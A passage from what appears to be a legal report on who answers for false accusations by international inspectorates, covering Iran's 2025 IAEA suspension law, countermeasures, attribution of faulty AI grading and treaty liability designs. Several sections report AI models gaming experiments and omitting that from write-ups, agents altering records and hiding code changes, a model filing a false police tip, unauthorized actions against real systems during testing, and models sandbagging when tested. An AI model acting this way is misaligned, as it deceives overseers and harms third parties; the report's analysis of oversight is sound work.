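Guideline 5 was more controversial. August Reinisch, the special rapporteur, had proposed that arbitration and judicial settlement "should be made available and more widely used". Some members feared that this would sound like a call for compulsory arbitration, and others doubted that courts always serve the weaker party better than negotiation does. The committee chose "accessible", which some members connected with practical obstacles such as cost, and added "as appropriate".

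The practice the Commission collected contains little about false accusations. In *Second report on the settlement of disputes*, Reinisch (2024) found that disputes between States and organizations often concern an organization's headquarters, status and immunities. Some States had never had a treaty dispute with an organization. But he recognized that a dispute can arise from an alleged breach that would make the organization responsible, so a claim over a wrong finding would fall within the draft.

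The guidelines are recommendations, so they would not give an accused State a new court. An organization could also argue that arbitration over its findings is not "appropriate". A State negotiating a new inspection agreement could still cite guideline 5 against an exclusion like the one in Article 22. Guideline 6 would not help a State in a hearing before a governing body, because such a hearing is neither arbitration nor judicial settlement.

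### Countermeasures against an organization

A State that cannot find a forum may stop cooperating. If it withholds something it owes, it needs a legal justification and may claim to be taking a countermeasure.

Articles 51 to 57 of the 2011 Articles set the conditions for countermeasures. The organization must actually be responsible for a wrongful act, and the State may act only to induce it to stop the breach and make reparation. The State may suspend only obligations it owes to that organization, and as far as possible in a way that lets it resume them later. It must also limit the effects on the organization's functions as far as possible, a condition absent from the 2001 rules on countermeasures between States.

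Countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury. They may not involve force or violate basic human rights, and the State must still respect the inviolability of the organization's staff, premises and archives. The State must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate, as it would before taking countermeasures against another State. If the wrongful act has ended and a tribunal with binding powers is considering the dispute, the State must suspend its countermeasures. Article 57 leaves open what other States may do in support.

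Article 52 sets tighter limits for members. A member's countermeasures must be consistent with the organization's rules, and the member must have no other appropriate way of obtaining compliance. If the organization has broken its own rules, the member may take countermeasures only where those rules provide for them.

These limits make it hard to justify withholding membership dues. Under the IAEA Statute, members must pay, and a member loses its vote if its arrears reach two years' contributions. One member did not vote when the Board voted on Iran in September 2026 because it was in arrears, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). An accused State that stopped paying could lose the vote it needs to correct the finding.

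### Iran's 2025 suspension law

On 25 June 2025, the day after the twelve-day war ended, Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. The president signed it on 2 July. Iranian state media, quoted by The Washington Times (2025), said the law obliges the government to "immediately suspend all cooperation" under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the safeguards agreement. Iran Daily's *Iranian Parliament moves to suspend cooperation with IAEA* (2025) says the law bans new cameras, inspectors and reports to the Agency. Officials who do not carry it out risk up to two years in prison. The suspension lasts until the Supreme National Security Council, Iran's highest security body, is satisfied that the country's nuclear sites and scientists are safe and its right to enrich uranium is secure.

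Iranian officials say that the law does not violate Iran's obligations because it suspends the safeguards agreement without ending it (Kwong, *The Implications of the Iran Nuclear Crisis Could Stretch Far Beyond Tehran*, 2025). The day after the president signed the law, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said that Iran remained committed to the agreement (The Irish Times, *Iran committed to Non-Proliferation Treaty, says foreign minister*, 2025). These statements do not answer the legal objection, because a State breaches a treaty still in force if it stops performing it without a justification.

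The Agency takes the opposite view. Grossi told the Board that a national law cannot create obligations for the IAEA (2025), and he informed Iran that implementation of the agreement could not be suspended "under any circumstances". He is plainly right about national law, but the second statement seems too absolute, because a valid countermeasure can excuse a State from performing a treaty that has no suspension clause.

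#### Whether the law qualifies as a countermeasure

Araghchi came close to invoking countermeasures when he said the conduct of Grossi and the Agency entitled Iran to take any measures necessary to defend itself. A countermeasures claim would face several difficulties.

Iran would first have to prove that the Agency had committed a wrongful act, and no tribunal has decided whether it did. Iran Daily reports that the Israeli and American attacks were one of the lawmakers' main reasons for the law, but those attacks are not the Agency's conduct. Iran also accused Grossi of failing in his duties under the IAEA Statute. As a member, Iran could not take countermeasures over a breach of the Statute unless the Agency's rules provided for them, and the Statute does not.

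The law's purpose is also a problem. RUSI notes that it is unclear who is supposed to give Iran the assurances it wants. The Agency cannot promise that nobody will bomb Iran again, so a suspension that lasts until Iran feels safe is not aimed mainly at making the Agency meet its obligations.

Iran also owes the other parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty a duty to accept safeguards under Article III. A countermeasure against the Agency could not excuse a breach of that duty to other parties, such as Japan or Brazil. This is probably the strongest objection, because it would remain even if Iran proved that the Agency had broken the safeguards agreement.

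The suspension also affects the Agency's central function. By November 2025 inspectors had not checked Iran's highly enriched uranium for five months, though they normally aim to verify it every month. The stock included an estimated 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60 per cent. The IAEA said it had lost "continuity of knowledge" about the material at the bombed sites. Even if Iran readmits inspectors, they may never be able to establish everything that happened in the meantime.

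In its favour, Iran did not fully apply the law at first. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power plant in late August 2025, and on 9 September Araghchi and Grossi agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. By 11 November, Iran counted 11 inspections since the end of August. These steps make its response look more proportionate and show that it was willing to negotiate. Iran formally cancelled the Cairo agreement after the Board adopted a critical resolution that month (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

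Iran would also have to explain why it did not use the procedures in its agreement. It could say that the agreement excludes Article 19 findings from arbitration. That is a fair answer for the finding itself, but Iran could have arbitrated its allegation that the Agency leaked secret data. On balance, the law does not meet the conditions for a countermeasure.

#### The defence of impossibility

By September 2026 Iran was relying on a different argument. Its ambassador told the Board that Iran had "neither stopped nor suspended its safeguards obligations", but that performance was impossible during continuing military operations, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. This argument is hard to reconcile with the text of the 2025 law, but it is a better legal defence because Article 23 of the 2001 articles excuses a State when an irresistible force beyond its control makes performance materially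 impossible.

The four governments behind the September resolution rejected the argument. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a statement published by the UK government, they said the Agency had made clear that no technical or nuclear safety reason kept inspectors out of the damaged sites. But the Agency withdrew its inspectors for safety reasons in June 2025, so it can hardly deny that war may prevent inspections.

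Impossibility could excuse Iran only where compliance was impossible, and only for as long as it remained so. In November 2025 the IAEA counted 13 declared facilities that the attacks had not affected, and Iran still refused some inspections there. It is also not obvious why the fighting would prevent Iran from sending a written report on its uranium. According to the UK Government, Iran gave inspectors no access to any nuclear facility in the period before the September 2026 vote. The renewed war may explain part of that refusal, but Iran would have to show this for each site.

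### Leaving the organization or the treaty

An accused State can leave the IAEA by written notice, but this does not end inspections. Article 26 of Iran's safeguards agreement keeps the agreement in force as long as Iran is a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea left the Agency in 1994, and its safeguards agreement remained in force.

To end the agreement, Iran would have to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty itself. A party may do so on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests. Kwong thinks Iran could make a fairly straightforward case that the attacks meet this test. She also warns that withdrawal would make it much harder to detect a decision to build a weapon, which could lead to further strikes.

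Even then, some inspections might resume. Article 23 of the safeguards agreement suspends Iran's older agreements, which cover only particular nuclear items, "while this Agreement is in force". If the safeguards agreement ended, the Agency could argue that the older ones applied again.

Withdrawal would not clear the State's name either, because the Board's finding would remain on record and other governments might take the withdrawal as confirmation of it. A State with a claim that arbitrators can hear would do better to start arbitration before it withdraws, because the Agency could otherwise argue that its consent to arbitration had ended with the agreement.

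## Who would answer for an erroneous AI evaluation

In State A's case, unlike Iran's, AI systems ran and graded the test, and the grading was faulty. No international tribunal appears to have decided who is responsible for such an error, so the answer has to come from the general rules. State A must attribute the evaluation to the inspectorate and then show that the inspectorate breached an obligation. Suppose State A's agreement contains the same main duties as Iran's safeguards agreement, including independent measurements, stated limits of accuracy and a reasonable opportunity for the accused State to answer.

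### Attributing the evaluation to the inspectorate

The simplest approach is to treat the AI system as a tool, like a camera or a spectrometer. Inspectorate staff chose the system, set up the test, received the result and passed it to the governing body. All of this is the organization's conduct under Article 6 of the 2011 Articles, so State A need not settle what kind of thing an AI agent is.

This approach is awkward when the system does something no employee decided on. Suppose an AI agent emailed the accusation to State A's chip suppliers without being told to. State A would have to complain about the staff who gave the agent an email account and failed to supervise it.

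State A could instead argue that the AI system is itself legally an agent of the inspectorate. Under Article 2(d), agents include any "entity" that an organization charges with one of its functions, and the International Law Commission explains that organizations do not act only through natural persons. Its commentary on Article 6 adds that people who act under an organization's instructions, direction or control are agents. An AI grader does roughly what a human assessor would do. If it were an agent, Article 8 would attribute even its unauthorized acts to the organization, which would solve the problem of the email.

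But the drafters were probably thinking of companies, committees and similar bodies. A tribunal would hesitate to call software an "entity" when it could usually reach the same result by calling it a tool. This difficulty does not arise if the inspectorate hired a company to run the evaluation, because the company would be an agent, like an outside laboratory, and its use of the software would be part of its conduct.

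Article 9, on adopted conduct, offers another basis for attribution if an outsider ran the evaluation without being asked, such as a university that later sent its results to the secretariat. According to the Commission, a tribunal can apply this rule without first deciding whether another basis exists.

Using someone else's act does not necessarily mean adopting it. Unknown individuals abducted the Bosnian Serb suspect Dragan Nikolić and delivered him to the NATO-led force in Bosnia, which handed him over to the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal. The tribunal held in 2002 that the force had not adopted the abduction as its own. The governing body's vote against State A is its own act whether or not it adopted the university's evaluation, so State A needs Article 9 only to attribute the flaws in the evaluation to the organization.

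### Errors that nobody can explain

Engineers cannot always say why an AI system gave a particular answer. The inspectorate might argue that it should not be held responsible for an error its staff could neither foresee nor explain.

This argument does not defeat attribution, because attribution depends on whose function the system was performing, not on why it went wrong. The Commission quotes the General Counsel of the International Monetary Fund, who took a similar view of human mistakes and wrote that attribution may apply even when an official exceeded his authority, "failed to follow rules" or "was negligent". The Commission also warns that denying attribution for unauthorized acts may deprive third parties of all redress. This concern applies at least as strongly to AI, since State A cannot bring a claim against a computer program.

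The inspectorate could also invoke Article 23 of the 2011 Articles, which gives organizations the same defence of impossibility that Iran has raised as a State. A grading fault rarely makes performance impossible, because the inspectorate could have repeated the test. The article also does not protect an organization that has assumed the risk of the event, and an inspectorate arguably assumes that risk when it buys an AI grader knowing that such systems make mistakes.

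If the agreement requires only reasonable care, the inspectorate may still benefit when an error goes unexplained, because State A would struggle to show what the staff did carelessly.

### The debate about a responsibility gap

Some writers think autonomous AI leaves a gap in responsibility. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that we normally hold a driver responsible for what a car does, but an autonomous AI agent may have no human operator. Responsibility for its acts could then become "so diffuse as to lose its bite". The paper suggests finding ways to hold accountable either the AI itself or an associated entity, such as its owner.

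*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) accepts that the law can ensure that a responsible human is identifiable, and considers this a substantial advance for current systems. But it argues that responsibility becomes increasingly "formal" once AI systems pursue their own goals and adapt their strategies, because the person who bears it no longer makes the decisions.

Two papers on cyber weapons take a different view of State responsibility. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that when a military command fields an autonomous system, attribution "does not turn on who or what executed the action", because the command is an organ of the State and its conduct is the State's conduct. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and adds that autonomy makes the separate question of individual responsibility less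 settled. An article in the humanitarian aid journal *Alternatives Humanitaires* also says that a State remains responsible for a wrongful act that involves AI.

Much less has been written about international organizations. *Many hands in the black box* (2024), a book chapter, says that debates about military AI often overlook these organizations. It suggests that their responsibility might largely mirror that of States, although the obligations that apply differ. Its main example is a surveillance drone that violates people's privacy. That wrong is better defined than a mistaken finding because a right to privacy already exists. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article proposing that States deploy AI agents built to obey particular treaties, treats responsibility for those agents as a question to settle within the scheme.

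The reasoning of the cyber papers applies well to an inspectorate, which is a single legal person whether an analyst or a program did the work. The objection that responsibility becomes "formal" is weaker here than it would be for an individual, because organizations have always answered for decisions their leaders did not personally make.

The case for a gap is stronger when it concerns evidence. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a "legal attribution gap" because the law must be able to establish whom an AI agent acted for, and with what authority, each time it acts. The paper argues that existing technical and legal processes cannot do this at the speed agents work, in a form a court could rely on. An inspectorate might run thousands of agents and be unable to reconstruct which of them changed a grade. Even if it could, it could withhold the records from State A because its archives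 are inviolable. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* points out a similar problem within States, which can keep all the records that international law requires without showing them to their own public.

### How often an alarm is right

Whether the inspectorate took enough care depends partly on how much a single result could prove. The following figures are invented, but the calculation applies to any search for rare violations.

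Suppose the inspectorate evaluates 2,000 models, of which 10 exceed the capability threshold. Its test detects 90 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of compliant models. It therefore flags 9 of the 10 models over the threshold and about 20 of the 1,990 compliant ones, so only about 31 per cent of its flags are correct. An official could truthfully tell the governing body that the test was wrong about only 1 per cent of compliant models, even though the accused State would be more likely to be innocent than guilty.

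The inspectorate can improve on this by testing the flagged models again with a different method. If the second test detects 95 per cent of violations and has a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, an average of 8.55 violators and one compliant model remain flagged. About 90 per cent of the remaining alarms are correct, and the inspectorate has lost few real violations.

The improvement depends on the two tests failing for different reasons. If both use the same wrong answer key, the second will repeat the first one's mistakes. If half of the original false alarms come from such a fault and the second test always repeats them, the remaining false alarms will outnumber the correct ones.

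| Procedure | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test only | 9 | 19.9 | 31% |
| Independent second test | 8.55 | 1.0 | 90% |
| Second test that shares half the false alarms | 8.55 | 10.4 | 45% |

Repeating a test can also raise the risk of a false accusation if the evaluator reports only the most incriminating result. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per run, a compliant model has an 18 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent runs. Across 1,990 compliant models, that would produce about 360 false accusations.

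AI agents have used this kind of selection in research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training technique, with 3,000 hours of processor time each. Neither model's results came close to those of a recent human invention. Both models repeated almost identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them.

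The experiment tested AI systems as inventors, not graders, so it gives no error rate for evaluations. It does show why an inspectorate should record every run, including those that found nothing.

### What care would require

The calculation matters legally because of the duties in the agreement. Under a rule like Article 30 of Iran's agreement, an inspectorate that reported an alarm without its error rates would breach the agreement, no matter how carefully it had run the test. Under a rule like Article 19, a governing body must take account of the degree of assurance, which it could hardly do if nobody had told it that such alarms were usually wrong.

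#### Validating the test

A careful inspectorate would first try its test on models whose abilities it already knew. It could not assume that a widely used benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) was sound. In October 2026 Epoch AI announced that it had reviewed more benchmarks and rated one as verified and three as flawed (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It lacked enough information to judge four others.

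A sound set of tasks can still give misleading scores if the setup is wrong. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on one reasoning benchmark with the official software, which discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and eventually removed older actions from view. When testers kept the reasoning and summarized the older material instead, the score rose to 38.3 per cent. If a treaty had set its threshold at 25 per cent, the same model would have complied under the official setup and broken the treaty under the other. States would therefore have to agree on the setup as well as the threshold, or an accused State could reasonably argue that it had never accepted the test used against it.

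METR (2026), an independent organization that tests AI models, wrote that it did not consider any of its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol "a robust measurement" of the model's capabilities. It relied partly on other benchmark scores and long-term trends to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. If that continues, an inspectorate will need wider margins of error to meet the same duty of care.

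Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently. If a model scored below its true ability as a result, the inspectorate would miss a violation rather than make a false accusation. But an inspectorate that expected this might begin to treat low scores as suspicious, and could then suspect a compliant State.

#### Keeping the logs

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how an automated review can miss evidence and how retained records help correct the error. To check whether its Claude models had reached real computer systems during security tests, the company used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Anthropic noticed only while preparing records for METR that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident.

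Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed in the second. The search found no other cases as severe as the four. Anthropic could not have done this search if it had kept only the conclusions of its tests.

State A also could not have shown that the grading was faulty without the original answers or a new test. If the inspectorate had deleted its logs, State A could ask a tribunal to rely on inferences instead. In the *Corfu Channel* case, the ICJ allowed Britain to rely more freely on inferences because Albania's exclusive control of its territory made direct proof difficult. An inspectorate has similar control over its archives. A tribunal might be reluctant to hold the lawful use of inviolability against it, but deleting records is harder to defend.

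Logs help only if they are accurate. Anthropic has also published case studies of AI agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. It says such agents may act against a user's instructions for aims that include shaping an evaluation and protecting another model. The case studies do not show how common this behaviour is, but they are a good reason to store the original outputs where the grader cannot change them.

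#### A person who can reject the result

An AI agent has already sent a false report to a public authority. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled out a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October, almost twelve weeks later. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators.

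Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of a sensitive form among four kinds of unintended action. Some of the cases involved US government websites, and the company rates the real-world impact of the cases it has found as minimal. The false report in Philadelphia did little damage because it never reached an investigator. The accusation against State A did more damage because the secretariat forwarded it and the governing body acted on it.

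The most important safeguard is therefore a person with the time, information and authority to reject a result. Owen and Bye explain that Epoch AI's researchers had to check each of the models' results because the write-ups left out so much. Such checks need not be expensive for an inspectorate. At three days each, an analyst could examine the 29 alarms in 87 working days, compared with 6,000 for all 2,000 evaluations. If an error could cause a loss of $400 million, an inspectorate that skipped this check would find it hard to show that it had taken reasonable care.

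Existing inspectorates leave the final decision to people. The IAEA has worked on machine-learning tools that help inspectors review surveillance images, and the OPCW launched a research challenge in 2024 to find uses for AI in its work. But a human vote alone does not satisfy a duty of care, because governors who see only a summary are unlikely to notice a grading error.

### The inspector who signed the report

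A claim against the inspector who signed the report would probably fail, even though the inspector is an obvious person to blame. Functional immunity would normally block a lawsuit over an honest official report, and neither the 2001 nor the 2011 articles make employees pay for an organization's breach.

AI also makes it harder to say what the inspector did wrong. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* describes how a commander can authorize an autonomous attack and later deny knowing what the system would do. An inspector who approved the test settings could likewise deny knowing how the AI would later grade the results.

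The inspectorate could discipline an inspector who had access to logs showing an obvious fault but signed the report without opening them. If managers had allowed only ten minutes for each report and given the inspector no access to the logs, the more serious failure would be theirs. For State A, attribution is the same in either case, because the inspector's conduct and the managers' conduct are both conduct of the organization.

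### The company that developed the grader

The inspectorate would probably have a contract with the developer, and State A would not. The contract might contain a warranty, which is a promise about how the product will perform, and an indemnity, which is a promise to cover some of the other party's losses. These promises normally protect only the inspectorate, so State A would benefit indirectly, if the inspectorate used money it recovered from the developer to compensate State A.

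A warranty may not cover the error. Suppose the developer promised a false-alarm rate of no more than 1 per cent. The grader in the example above stayed within that limit and still flagged about 20 compliant models. The inspectorate would have a better claim if the fault raised the rate to 5 per cent, or if the developer had concealed a known defect.

Software contracts also commonly limit the supplier's liability. If the inspectorate paid $2 million a year and the contract capped liability at one year's fees, it could recover at most 0.5 per cent of a $400 million loss. It could negotiate a higher cap, but few developers would accept unlimited liability for how foreign governments react.

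State A or its companies might sue the developer directly under national law. Selling to an international organization does not by itself give the developer immunity. The developer also cannot shift liability to its product. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) explains that the law of civil wrongs treats an AI system much like a dog, as an object that can cause harm without being legally responsible for it.

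The type of loss is a larger obstacle. Product liability law mainly covers personal injury and property damage, while State A lost trade. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But only natural persons can claim under it, for harm such as injury, damage to private property or loss of personal data, so neither State A nor a company that could not import chips would qualify.

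A negligence claim might avoid those limits, but courts in England and many American states restrict claims for purely financial loss. The developer would also argue that the inspectorate chose how to use the grader, the governing body chose to believe it, and three governments chose to stop trading. State A's best case would be against a developer that knew the grader was faulty and what the inspectorate would use it for, but said nothing.

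### The State that supplied the tool

A government might give the inspectorate an AI grader, much as member States now supply intelligence and staff. If the government honestly believed that the grader worked, it would probably not be responsible under Article 58 of the 2011 Articles. Even if it knew that the grader was biased against State A's models, it would be responsible under that article only if the other conditions were also met, including that the inspectorate itself had committed a wrongful act.

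The answer changes if the State also operates the system. Some governments have bodies that test AI models, such as the UK AI Security Institute. Such a body might run the test under its government's orders and send the inspectorate only the result. The test would then be that government's conduct. The inspectorate would answer for relying on the result, and perhaps for the test itself if it adopted the test as its own.

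Government testers can also cause harm during a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a security exercise in which UK AISI deliberately gave the model Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations. If something similar happened while an inspectorate was testing State A's model, the owners of the damaged systems would have their own complaints, whether or not the finding against State A was correct.

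A private developer's home State is less likely to be held responsible. Under the 2001 articles, a company's conduct is attributable to a State only in certain situations, such as when the State directed or controlled it. The ICJ set a high standard for this in *Nicaragua* (1986). As *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* notes, the Court held that financing, organizing and equipping an armed group was not enough, even combined with selecting its targets and planning the whole operation. Subsidizing a company that makes AI graders would fall far short of that standard.

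Using a supplied tool may also conflict with the inspectorate's own duties. Article 7 of Iran's agreement requires independent measurements. If a rival of State A built the grader and the inspectorate could not examine how it worked, State A could argue that the measurement was not independent. The inspectorate could reply that it had validated the grader itself. This would be a good answer if it had tested the grader on models from several countries instead of relying on the supplier's own figures.

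### The three States that stopped the shipments

If the three States broke a trade treaty and justified the breach as a countermeasure, they acted at their own risk, because State A had committed no wrongful act. The use of AI does not change that rule, though it may affect how they defend themselves and whom they blame.

Governments that relied on an erroneous AI evaluation could say they trusted a technical result they could not check. This might support a defence under a treaty exception that depends on a government's honest or reasonable belief about its security.

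If the three States had to compensate State A, they might try to recover the money from the inspectorate. Article 48 of the 2011 Articles preserves any right of recourse between parties responsible for the same wrongful act, but it does not create one, and stopping the shipments is a different act from mishandling the evaluation. The States would therefore need another legal basis, such as a term in the inspectorate's founding treaty.

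The inspectorate's position would depend heavily on what it had told the States. If it had reported that alarms of this kind were right only 31 per cent of the time, it could argue that the States caused the loss by acting on a result it had described as unreliable. If it had called the violation "confirmed", it could hardly argue that it had not expected the States to believe it.

### Who would probably be responsible, and who would pay

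Suppose the secretariat reported State A after an automated evaluation with no error rate, no retest and no analyst's review of the grading. The inspectorate would probably be responsible if its agreement contained duties like those in Articles 19 and 30 of Iran's agreement. The later retest found the fault, which suggests that an earlier one would have found it too.

The outcome would probably be different if the inspectorate had validated the grader, obtained the same result from a second method, disclosed the error rates and given State A time to answer. An error that remained after all those checks would not be a breach unless the agreement guaranteed a correct result. A State that had refused to let inspectors run a second test would be in an even weaker position.

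Even if the inspectorate were responsible, State A might not be paid. If the agreement copied Article 22 of Iran's safeguards agreement, State A could not take a dispute over the finding to arbitration, and the inspectorate could refuse to settle. If the inspectorate did pay a $400 million award, and its members shared the cost on the usual scale, a State A that contributed 2 per cent of the budget would fund $8 million of its own award. The developer would probably pay only a small share.

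State A is more likely to get substantial compensation from the three States, but only if they broke their trade treaties and a tribunal has jurisdiction over them. If only one of them had such a treaty and accounted for $150 million of the lost trade, State A could recover at most that amount from it. State A and its companies would probably have to bear the other $250 million, even though the inspectorate made the mistake.

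## How a treaty could allocate the cost of a false accusation

Article 64 of the 2011 Articles allows states negotiating an inspection treaty to decide in advance who pays for a false accusation. Treaties on the seabed and space, and the UN's rules on peacekeeping claims, already divide the cost of an organization's mistakes in different ways.

### Full damages at the Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority controls mining on the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. Under Annex III, Article 22 of the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, it is liable to its contractors for damage from wrongful acts in the exercise of its powers, including leaks of industrial secrets by its staff. Contractors are likewise liable to the Authority. Each side's liability is for "the actual amount of damage", taking into account the other side's part in causing it, and the article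 sets no cap.

The Authority is immune from suit in national courts, but the Convention gives these claims to a special chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. Under Article 189, the chamber can award damages for a breach but cannot replace the Authority's discretion with its own. An AI treaty could similarly let judges decide whether the governing body had heard State A, while leaving the governing body to decide how much weight to give a test result.

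Those who want the organization held responsible would welcome this design. Defenders of immunity could accept much of it, since their best arguments concern national courts. Those who want the governments that acted held responsible would object that the three States that stopped the shipments would pay only their share of the budget.

State A would still have to prove a wrongful act, so it would get no compensation for an error that careful inspectors made. This limits the pressure on inspectors, who would not expose the organization to a claim if they followed the agreed procedures. The Seabed Disputes Chamber in Hamburg noted a similar gap in its 2011 advisory opinion on States that sponsor seabed contractors. Damage could go uncompensated if a contractor ran out of money and its sponsoring State had met its obligations. The chamber suggested that the International Seabed Authority consider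 a trust fund for such cases.

### Members as guarantors in space law

The 1972 Space Liability Convention makes a State that launches a space object absolutely liable for damage the object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight, so the victim need not prove fault. *Outer Space Liability for Damages*, an encyclopedia article, notes that the earlier Outer Space Treaty also did not expressly require fault, or even a wrongful act.

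Article XXII extends these rules to international organizations that accept them, if most of their members are parties to both treaties. The organization and any members that are parties to the Convention are then "jointly and severally liable", so the claimant can recover the whole sum from any of them. But the claimant must go to the organization first, and can turn to those members only if the organization has not paid a sum "agreed or determined to be due" within six months.

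The members therefore guarantee a debt whose amount is already fixed. If a tribunal awarded State A $400 million and the inspectorate had paid only $100 million after six months, State A could demand the remaining $300 million from one wealthy member, which would have to seek contributions from the others.

Unlike the general law, this design protects State A if the organization cannot pay. However, a wealthy member that might have to pay $300 million would want to check every sensitive report before its release, and inspectors might find it harder to accuse that member's friends. The design also only partly satisfies those who want governments to answer for their own conduct, because a member that voted against the finding is as liable as one that promoted it.

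The Convention covers death, injury and damage to property. An AI treaty that borrowed its rules would have to add lost trade to that list, or State A would recover nothing. Strict rules don't guarantee full payment either. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union settled for 3 million.

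### Limits on peacekeeping claims

The UN accepts that it must pay for some of the damage its peacekeepers cause, but it limits the amount. In the mid-1990s the UN Secretary-General estimated that settling claims against the United Nations Peace Forces, the UN's operations in the former Yugoslavia, would cost $15.5 million. On 26 June 1998 the General Assembly adopted resolution 52/247, *Third-party liability*, without a vote. The resolution bars claims submitted more than six months after the victim suffered or discovered the damage, or more than a year after the operation's mandate ended, unless the circumstances are exceptional.

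A United Nations (1998) press release on the text gives a limit of $50,000 per individual for economic loss and burial expenses. The October 1997 draft, the UN General Assembly's *Third-party liability* (1997), also excludes payment for pain and suffering and ties awards below the cap to local standards. It lets only the Secretary-General decide which losses are impossible to verify, and it endorses the view that the UN is not liable for damage arising from "operational necessity".

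An inspectorate should be wary of copying these terms. The cap applies per person, not per event, so 10,000 deaths, roughly the toll of the Haitian cholera epidemic, could still cost the UN up to $500 million. A false finding usually harms one very large victim, so a cap per finding or per year would better protect the inspectorate's budget. An exception for "verification necessity" could bar almost every claim, since inspectors can describe nearly any report as necessary.

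Defenders of immunity would like a cap because it makes liability predictable, and it would also reduce inspectors' financial reason to stay silent. Supporters of responsibility can object that in peacekeeping the UN sets the limit on what it owes. The UN General Assembly draft partly addresses this objection because it includes a request that the Secretary-General write the limits into the UN's agreements with host States. A cap in an inspection treaty would be even easier to defend, because State A would have accepted it by joining.

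### What the draft AI agreements provide

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, wants governments to stop work towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, sets out fifteen draft articles. The United States and China would form the initial Executive Council, and a Coalition Technical Body would serve as the inspectorate. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares the plan to the nuclear non-proliferation agreements.

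None of the fifteen articles deals with immunity, compensation for a false accusation or an independent tribunal. Scher and colleagues do discuss compensation for people and companies that hand over their chips, but not for wrongly accused States.

Under Article XI of the draft, a Party that suspects another of a violation notifies it, and the suspected Party must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that does not settle the matter, the accuser can ask the Executive Council to help adjudicate it. If the Council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, make the Party give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These include cyberattacks and military strikes on AI facilities as a last resort. This procedure is for disputes between Parties, so it does not clearly cover a complaint that the technical body made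 a mistake.

The draft also shifts the risk of error onto the accused. Under the general law of countermeasures, a government that acts on a mistaken belief does so at its own risk. Article XII of the draft lets a State take Protective Actions on "credible evidence", and the other Parties promise not to retaliate if the action is measured. The Council later reviews whether the action was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted. An attack based on credible but false evidence might pass that review, and the innocent State would bear the loss. Since Council decisions require consensus, the United States or China could probably block a ruling against its own action.

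Scher and colleagues made this choice because they believe that superintelligence could kill everyone, so waiting for certainty could be fatal. This is a reason to let governments act early, but it does not explain why an innocent State should bear the losses from a mistake. Promising to compensate that State afterwards would not delay any action.

Compensation would arguably matter more under this draft than in State A's case, because the technical body could cause losses directly. It must approve every transfer of AI chips, and it can require chips to stay off when it cannot verify their use. If it blocked a delivery because of a faulty evaluation, it could not blame the loss on another government's free decision.

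An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its dispute procedure is nearly the same, but its Council has 15 States and decides most matters by majority. Its *Article III* sets up the agency's organs and requires all members to fund the agency's budget, but does not mention legal personality, immunity or liability. In the later draft, only Council members pay, so State A would not help fund its own award.

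The earlier version's drafters admit that they are "not well-versed in international law" and expect experts to revise it, so their omission of liability is little evidence of what governments would accept. Research on verification often leaves out liability too. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) ends its analysis at the detection of a violation and sets legal barriers aside, though it warns that they may matter sooner than technical ones. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists three further treaty proposals, from the campaign group PauseAI, from Tolga Bilge, and from Miotti and Wasil. Each would create a new international body, which would need some rule for handling its mistakes.

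### A claims commission

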